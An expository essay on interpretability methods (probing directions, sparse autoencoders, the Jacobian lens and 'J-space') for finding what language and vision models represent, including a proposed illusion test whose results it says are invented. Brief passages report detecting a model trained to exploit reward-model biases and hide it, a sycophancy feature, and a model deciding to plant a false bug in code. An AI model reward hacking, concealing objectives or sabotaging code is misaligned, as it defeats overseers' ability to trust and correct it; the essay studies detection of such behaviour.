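A vision-language model can learn the lengths of two lines by seeing them or by reading their measurements. This lets researchers look for an appearance without labeling one. The test below is a proposal, and its results are invented.

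To find the first direction, d_picture, the researcher shows the model pictures of plain lines that really differ in length. She takes the average activation when the lower line is longer and subtracts the average when the upper line is longer. To find the second direction, d_text, she gives the model pictures in which the lines are too blurred to compare, along with their measurements in words, and does the same subtraction. Both calculations have to use the same layer and position.

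In the toy network from the argument about illusions, with an appearance direction u and a judgement direction v, seeing a real difference changes both, so d_picture is u + v. Reading the measurements changes only the judgement, so d_text is v. She can then remove the part of d_picture that lies along d_text:

$$d_{\text{appearance}} = d_{\text{picture}} - \frac{d_{\text{picture}} \cdot d_{\text{text}}}{d_{\text{text}} \cdot d_{\text{text}}}\; d_{\text{text}}$$

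In the toy network, the subtraction leaves exactly u. In a real network, u and v may not be at right angles, and then the subtraction also removes some of the appearance. The remainder could also encode something irrelevant, such as whether the picture is sharp, so she has to check that it still predicts which of two new plain lines is longer.

Next, she tells the model that the lines in a Müller-Lyer figure measure the same length, then shows it the figure. This order lets the language model's layers use the measurements to revise the visual tokens. If the measurements came after the picture, they couldn't reach those tokens, and any illusion there would persist for that reason alone. If the appearance reading still favours the line with reversed arrowheads, and switches when the arrowheads swap places, the model has had a chance to correct the illusion and hasn't.

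**Changing one at a time.** She uses figures whose arrowheads make the upper line look longer, and pushes the activations towards "lower line longer" along each direction. Each push should be about as large as the change that a real 10 percent difference produces, to avoid the kind of damage that the anger direction caused. She applies it at the visual tokens, before the question. A push at the end of the question might only switch the model between reporting looks and reporting facts, as the selectors did for Anna's cup. Suppose the pushes raise the share of answers naming the lower line by these amounts:

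| Push | "Which line looks longer?" | "Which line is actually longer?" |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance direction | 60 points | 6 points |
| Judgement direction | 8 points | 50 points |
| Random direction of equal size | 2 points | 2 points |

Following Steele and colleagues, she subtracts the random effect and divides the wrong direction's effect on each question by the right direction's effect:

$$R_{\text{fact}} = \frac{6 - 2}{50 - 2} \approx 0.08, \qquad R_{\text{looks}} = \frac{8 - 2}{60 - 2} \approx 0.10$$

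Both are well below 0.30, the limit that Steele and colleagues used, though she should choose her own limit before running any model. She should also test removing each direction without pushing along it. Removing the appearance direction should weaken the illusion in answers about looks without changing answers about fact, and removing the judgement direction should do the reverse.

This pattern should appear only after the correction. When a model has only the picture to go on, its judgement presumably depends on how the lines look, so changing the appearance should change both answers.

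A model might also pass the test if it has learned that people see the line with reversed arrowheads as longer, and its representation of what people see happens to lie along the appearance direction. The researcher can check for this by measuring the size of the illusion. Suppose the probe's reading for the figure matches its reading for plain lines that differ in length by 8 percent. If she shortens the line that looks longer by about 8 percent and gives the model the new measurements, the reading should fall to zero. The model's answer about which line looks longer should switch at about the same point. A model that has learned only which line people choose would not be expected to switch there. Unusual arrowhead angles would make it harder for the model to rely on published figures for the size of the illusion.

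The same check would help detect a probe that measures the width of the whole figure. Its reading would reach zero when the widths matched, but the model's answers would probably switch at a different point.

Three outcomes would count against a separate appearance:

- *The correction removes it.* The appearance reading falls to zero along with the judgement. If the model still answers that one line looks longer, it is probably describing what people see.
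- *The two directions do the same thing.* Either push changes both answers by similar amounts, which suggests that a single representation of length serves both questions.
- *The appearance direction does nothing.* The reading persists, but neither pushing along the direction nor removing it affects any answer or any other task that depends on length. The model then carries the information without using it, so the reading fails the use condition.

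Any of these results at a single layer could mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place. To rule out an appearance that lies along a single direction, she would need to find the same result at every layer and show that her method can detect and change the model's representation of real differences in length. Even then, the model could encode an appearance in a more complicated form.

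## Methods that read many representations at once, and what they leave out

The two-way test checks for an appearance that a researcher already suspects is there. A full account of what a network represents would also have to cover contents that nobody thought to look for, and nobody can train a probe for each of those. Several methods instead take a network's activations and return a list of contents.

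### Logging thoughts and perceptions

The most ambitious proposal is Chalmers's thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes that would be derived from a full description of its computation and any relevant facts about its surroundings. His sample log for a chess program has four entries: the goal of winning, the judgement (with a probability of 0.8) that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Each entry gives both an attitude and its content, which a belief probe's single number can't do.

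A complete log would be endless, because each belief p brings with it countless beliefs of the form "p or q". Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent (currently active) attitudes, logging only the most significant ones, or searching for attitudes that meet some criterion. The first option is the most principled, since hardly any of the "p or q" beliefs are ever active, but it omits whatever the system knows and isn't using. Ranking attitudes by significance requires someone to choose a scale. A search finds only the attitudes someone chooses to look for, which is the problem the log was supposed to solve.

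A log of propositions can also leave out differences in mechanism. One chess program might judge that a queen move wins after examining thousands of continuations, while another makes the same judgement because it recognises the position. Their logs could match exactly, although the programs might play very differently if one pawn stood elsewhere. Chalmers would add "mechanism logging", which records the internal processes behind each attitude, and "reason logging", which links attitudes to the earlier ones that led to them. He accepts that algorithmic explanations often predict behaviour better, but thinks that attitudes supply reasons and generalisations that those explanations miss. The two programs also differ in what they represent. The searching program represents thousands of positions that it considers and rejects, and a log of its most significant attitudes would omit nearly all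 of them.

Chalmers suggests "perception logging" for perception, whose contents may go beyond language. The log could give its reader the experience itself or specify the content mathematically. A mathematical entry for the Müller-Lyer figure might record the apparent lengths, 100 and 108 millimetres, separately from the judgement that both lines measure 100. Nobody has built such a log. Chalmers notes that a model's written chain of thought, which may look like a ready-made log, often misdescribes the internal process and probably omits important attitudes.

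### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds contents without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary, then tries to rebuild the activation from them. In the basic version,

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

where h is the activation, f lists how strongly each feature is active, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

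$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activation accurately while keeping the total feature activity low. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. Training favors using the third direction alone because the total activity is then 5 instead of 7. If the activation is instead (3, 4.5), the same feature with activity 5 leaves (0, 0.5) unexplained, which is 0.9 percent of the activation's squared length. Researchers report the same kind of measurement for whole datasets, usually after subtracting the average activation. The unexplained share depends on the size of the dictionary, the sparsity and the layer.

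In 2024, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, only about 100 of which were active at a time. Chalmers reports that just under half of the features seemed interpretable when Claude was used to interpret them. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge obsessively. But only slightly more than half of London's 32 boroughs had their own feature. Chalmers thinks a larger autoencoder with more training might find many of the missing concepts.

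A feature's label can also mislead. One feature was active when the model was being sycophantic, but it may have marked a tendency in the model rather than something the model represented, since a person can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery. And most features correspond to concepts rather than propositions, so a log of them couldn't distinguish a belief that Australia is hot from a wish that it were.

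Sparsity makes appearances particularly hard to separate from judgements. In the toy network from the argument about illusions, h = au + bv, where a is the appearance and b is the judgement. In ordinary images a and b are equal, so one feature along u + v rebuilds every activation perfectly and is sparser than separate features for u and v. On the corrected Müller-Lyer figure, where h = u, this feature is active at half its usual strength, and the rebuilt activation misses half of the original's squared length. The overall error would hardly reveal this. If half of the ordinary images show a longer lower line and one image in 10,000 is an illusion, only about 0.005 percent of the total squared length is missing.

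### Descriptions in ordinary language

Other methods return sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes several. A researcher can insert an activation into a prompt that asks the model to explain it, or train a separate model to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder but encodes the activation as text. One part writes a description, another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and training rewards a close match.

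These methods can express relations between concepts, such as who did what to whom, that a list of features can't. But they take more compute, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that the descriptions may include things that aren't in the activation. This risk is serious with a famous illusion. A describer that recognises the Müller-Lyer figure from an activation could add that the lower line looks longer, because it was trained on text that describes this effect.

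A low reconstruction error is only partial evidence that a description is accurate, because the description can contain enough correct detail to rebuild most of an activation and still include an invented sentence. A researcher could delete each sentence in turn and check whether the reconstruction gets worse. If deleting "the lower line looks longer" makes no difference, the reconstruction didn't depend on that sentence.

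### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues developed a method that takes less compute, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), to find the words that an activation makes a model ready to output, whether or not it does. Slightly changing one number in an activation at layer ℓ changes the final layer's numbers at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of how fast each final-layer number changes with each number at layer ℓ.

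On a single prompt, the table mixes the model's general readiness to say something with whatever it happens to be doing in that context. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the tables over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, and over all pairs of positions in which the change comes at position t and the effect at t or later:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

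To read an activation, they apply this averaged table and then the model's own output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix W_U turns a final-layer activation into a score for every token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

For example, suppose an activation is (2, 0.5) and the vocabulary has two words. In the final layer, the first entry is the score for "river" and the second is the score for "spider". If the layers in between swap the entries, on average, then J turns the activation into (0.5, 2), and without the rescaling, "spider" gets a probability of 0.82. An older method called the logit lens leaves J out, so it would give "river" a probability of 0.82. The logit lens works well in late layers, where activations are already close to their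 final form, but often returns nonsense in earlier ones.

Each row of W_U J is a direction for one token, so the J-lens is much like a set of linear probes, one for every token in the vocabulary. Its directions come from cause and effect inside the model instead of from labelled examples.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens at middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two amounts, which changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, swapping produced the answer that matched the new word 70 percent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent for Haiku 4.5.

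The lens can also reveal things that nobody wrote a probe for. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model that had been trained to exploit biases in the systems that scored its answers, and to hide this. Even on questions like "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens. Neither word appeared when they applied the lens to a comparison model, or when they applied the logit lens to the trained model. But the researchers knew the hidden objective and counted those two words. Someone who didn't know the objective would have had to notice the words among others like "assistant", "bot" and "prompt".

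A list of words doesn't specify the attitude either. The word "fake" appeared in one test while Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario that researchers had made up, in another while Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, and in a third when Opus 4.6 decided to plant a false bug in some code. It accompanied two judgements about the input and one plan, and we can tell them apart only from the transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts fit together. The lens also has no entry for a concept without a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some readouts make no sense to the researchers.

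### The J-space and what lies outside it

Gurnee and colleagues call the content that the lens captures the J-space. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so combining enough J-lens directions can usually produce any activation. The researchers therefore define an activation's J-space part as the closest approximation that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. This part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions could explain.

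That small part has a large effect. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In another, they asked it two-step questions like the one about the spider. They found a direction for each concept without using the lens, split it into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped one concept for another along each part. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the direction's variance in the naming experiment and about 10 to 15 percent with the two-step questions.

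| What they exchanged | New item among top five words | New answer to two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part would have looked negligible if judged by variance alone. The last row suggests that the remainder affected these answers mainly by changing the J-space later.

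Other abilities don't depend on the J-space in this way. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and exchanged the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French":

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
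| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently had another representation of the language, which it used to continue the text and to notice an inserted French sentence.

In a related experiment, the model continued passages whose lines all broke at about the same width. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

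While the model is only continuing the text, its character count guides what it writes, but the lens does not detect the count. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a representation that is left out by a readout of content the model can put into words. It also complicates belief probes, because feeding in "this line has 46 characters" may prompt the model to bring the count into the J-space. A correct reading would then show that the model can make the count available there, but not that the count was already there while the model was breaking lines.

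To see more generally which abilities survive, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and performance on summarising, translating and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model still classified sentiment, judged whether sentences were grammatical and found answers in a given text about as well as before. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them in the J-space.

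The removal hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but badly affected performance on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options. Gurnee and colleagues call the surviving abilities "automatic" and admit that they can't predict which tasks will survive. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined as surviving the removal, but then the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true by definition. About 25 directions are typically active at once, so some of the surviving tasks may have used directions that weren't removed.

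The lens may also miss content that words could express. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readouts are mostly noise, either because those layers hold no such content or because the averaged table is too crude that far from the output. Gurnee and colleagues expect that models able to generate images might develop a visual counterpart to the J-space. A lens that returns words is poorly suited to identifying the Müller-Lyer appearance, because "longer" in the readout could come from an appearance, a judgement or a learned description, and no single word means "8 percent longer".

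### The comparison with human consciousness

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, which holds that specialised processes do most of the brain's work and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can use. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, find close parallels with the J-space in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Information in the J-space is reportable and widely available, and the J-space holds only a little at a time. They also list differences, such as the model's lack of a body, lasting memories of events, and the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

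Dehaene and Naccache mention a 1995 finding that some visual illusions change how people see and describe the sizes of things without necessarily changing how they move their hands. If so, a person can report the misleading appearance but not the state that guides her hand correctly. A readout of her reportable content would include the illusion and leave out the accurate representation of size. They think models may show a similar gap, since earlier work found that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. However, they consider the evidence insufficient so far.

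Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether content enters the J-space all at once, as the theory claims for the brain. They fed the model blends of two country names in ordinary sentences. In early layers, the activation tracked the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, the activation was close to that for one country or the other. A lens reading from the later layers would therefore show one country without showing that the blend had been almost even.

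The model's capacity was another open question. Twenty-five active words is far more than the three or four items that people can usually hold in mind, but many of those words express the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any point, and only one or two at any single layer.

The commentary isn't an independent check of the results, because Dehaene and Naccache exchanged drafts with Anthropic during the work and suggested some of the experiments. The main findings come from Anthropic's own models, but Gurnee and colleagues have released code so that others can apply the lens to open models.

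### Simple features and complex ones

The J-space is small in variance but important for reasoning. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, had already shown in a controlled setting how badly variance can mislead. They trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones to report two features:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

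The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard one is 1 when an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature determined exactly one output. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature explained over half of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent.

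Learning order explains part of the gap, since training the hard feature first narrowed it, but the easy feature still dominated. Hard features can also be computed in more ways. A network can work out whether exactly one of X and Y is true by checking "X or Y, but not both", or by checking "X without Y, or Y without X". Each method leaves a different pattern in the activations, and the hard feature's variance may be spread across several of these patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern that involved the hard feature's inputs, the gap disappeared, but only in networks that had learned the hard feature first. This count required knowing which inputs mattered, which researchers seldom know for a language model.

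Suppose a network's activation is h = 3Eu + Hv, where u and v are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the easy feature E and the hard feature H are each equally likely to be 1 or −1. E contributes a variance of 9 and H a variance of 1. A readout that keeps only u rebuilds 90 percent of the variance, but if the network had to use the rebuilt activations, its answers about H would be no better than guessing. Keeping every small component doesn't solve this, because many of them are noise.

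These were small networks with artificial tasks. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind language models, and in image networks, though some combinations of task and training method weakened or reversed the biases. In their later paper, they describe the practical danger as a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study whatever is easiest to detect. In studies of perception, researchers could find a strong signal for what a picture shows and overlook a weaker one for how it looks.

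### Representations that leave little trace

Lampinen and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simplified version works for addition. To hide 12 and 30, we pick two random masks, 55 and 81, add one to each number and keep the last two digits, which gives 67 and 11. Somebody who has only these can add them and return 78. The masks add up to 136, so we subtract the last two digits, 36, and get 42, the sum of 12 and 30. Because the masks are random, someone who doesn't have them can't learn anything about 12, 30 or 42 from 67, 11 and 78. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation made of additions and multiplications.

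A network that worked this way would contain information about the numbers that the right decoder could recover, and it would use that information at every step. But a linear probe or a search for the largest sources of variance would not find it. The example shows only that such a system is possible. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for many practical uses, and similar inefficiency may lead trained networks to use simpler formats.

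Some information can't be read from a single direction. Suppose a network represents a compass bearing θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. A probe along the first axis returns 0.5 for both 60 and 300 degrees, and a probe along any other single direction also gives the same value for some pairs of bearings. Probing both axes identifies every bearing. A method that assigns one direction to each concept might return separate features for "north" and "north-east" without showing that bearings form a circle.

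The J-lens may have this kind of trouble with numbers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts with different questions about them. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the format it uses to work with them may not match the directions for the number words.

### Measuring what is missing

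Researchers can measure how much of an activation a readout fails to rebuild, but this treats variance as importance. They can also put the rebuilt activation back into the network and see how much worse its predictions get. If L is the network's average prediction loss, then

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where "removed" means that an uninformative activation replaces the original. With losses of 10 for removed, 2.4 for rebuilt and 2 for original, the share is 95 percent. This measures importance more directly, but it is an average. If a missing feature matters for one token in 10,000 and raises the loss there by 8, the share falls by only 0.01 percentage points, even if that feature is the one the researcher is looking for.

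Even a perfect reconstruction score wouldn't show that the account is complete. Copying every number in an activation gives zero error and a recovered share of 100 percent, but it doesn't explain what any of the numbers represent. Each part that a readout preserves still needs a correct interpretation, supported by its own evidence.

Another way to test a method is to remove what it has read and check whether the network's behaviour survives. The Spanish continuation survived the exchange of "Spanish" and "French", which revealed a representation that the J-lens had missed. If the behaviour had not survived, that would have shown only that the network needed the removed content, and the J-lens could still have missed other representations. Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers usually intervene on features that an earlier analysis found, so the tests miss whatever that analysis overlooked.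 A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute, which makes the one under study look like the only one.

Their main recommendation is to describe a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then look for the representations behind each part of it. The small networks take 32 zeros and ones as input, so a computer could check an account of them against all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so any test covers almost none of them. Even a readout that predicted the answer to every prompt could omit a state. If one layer computed a state, another used it and a later layer cancelled the result, the state would meet the use condition without ever changing an answer.
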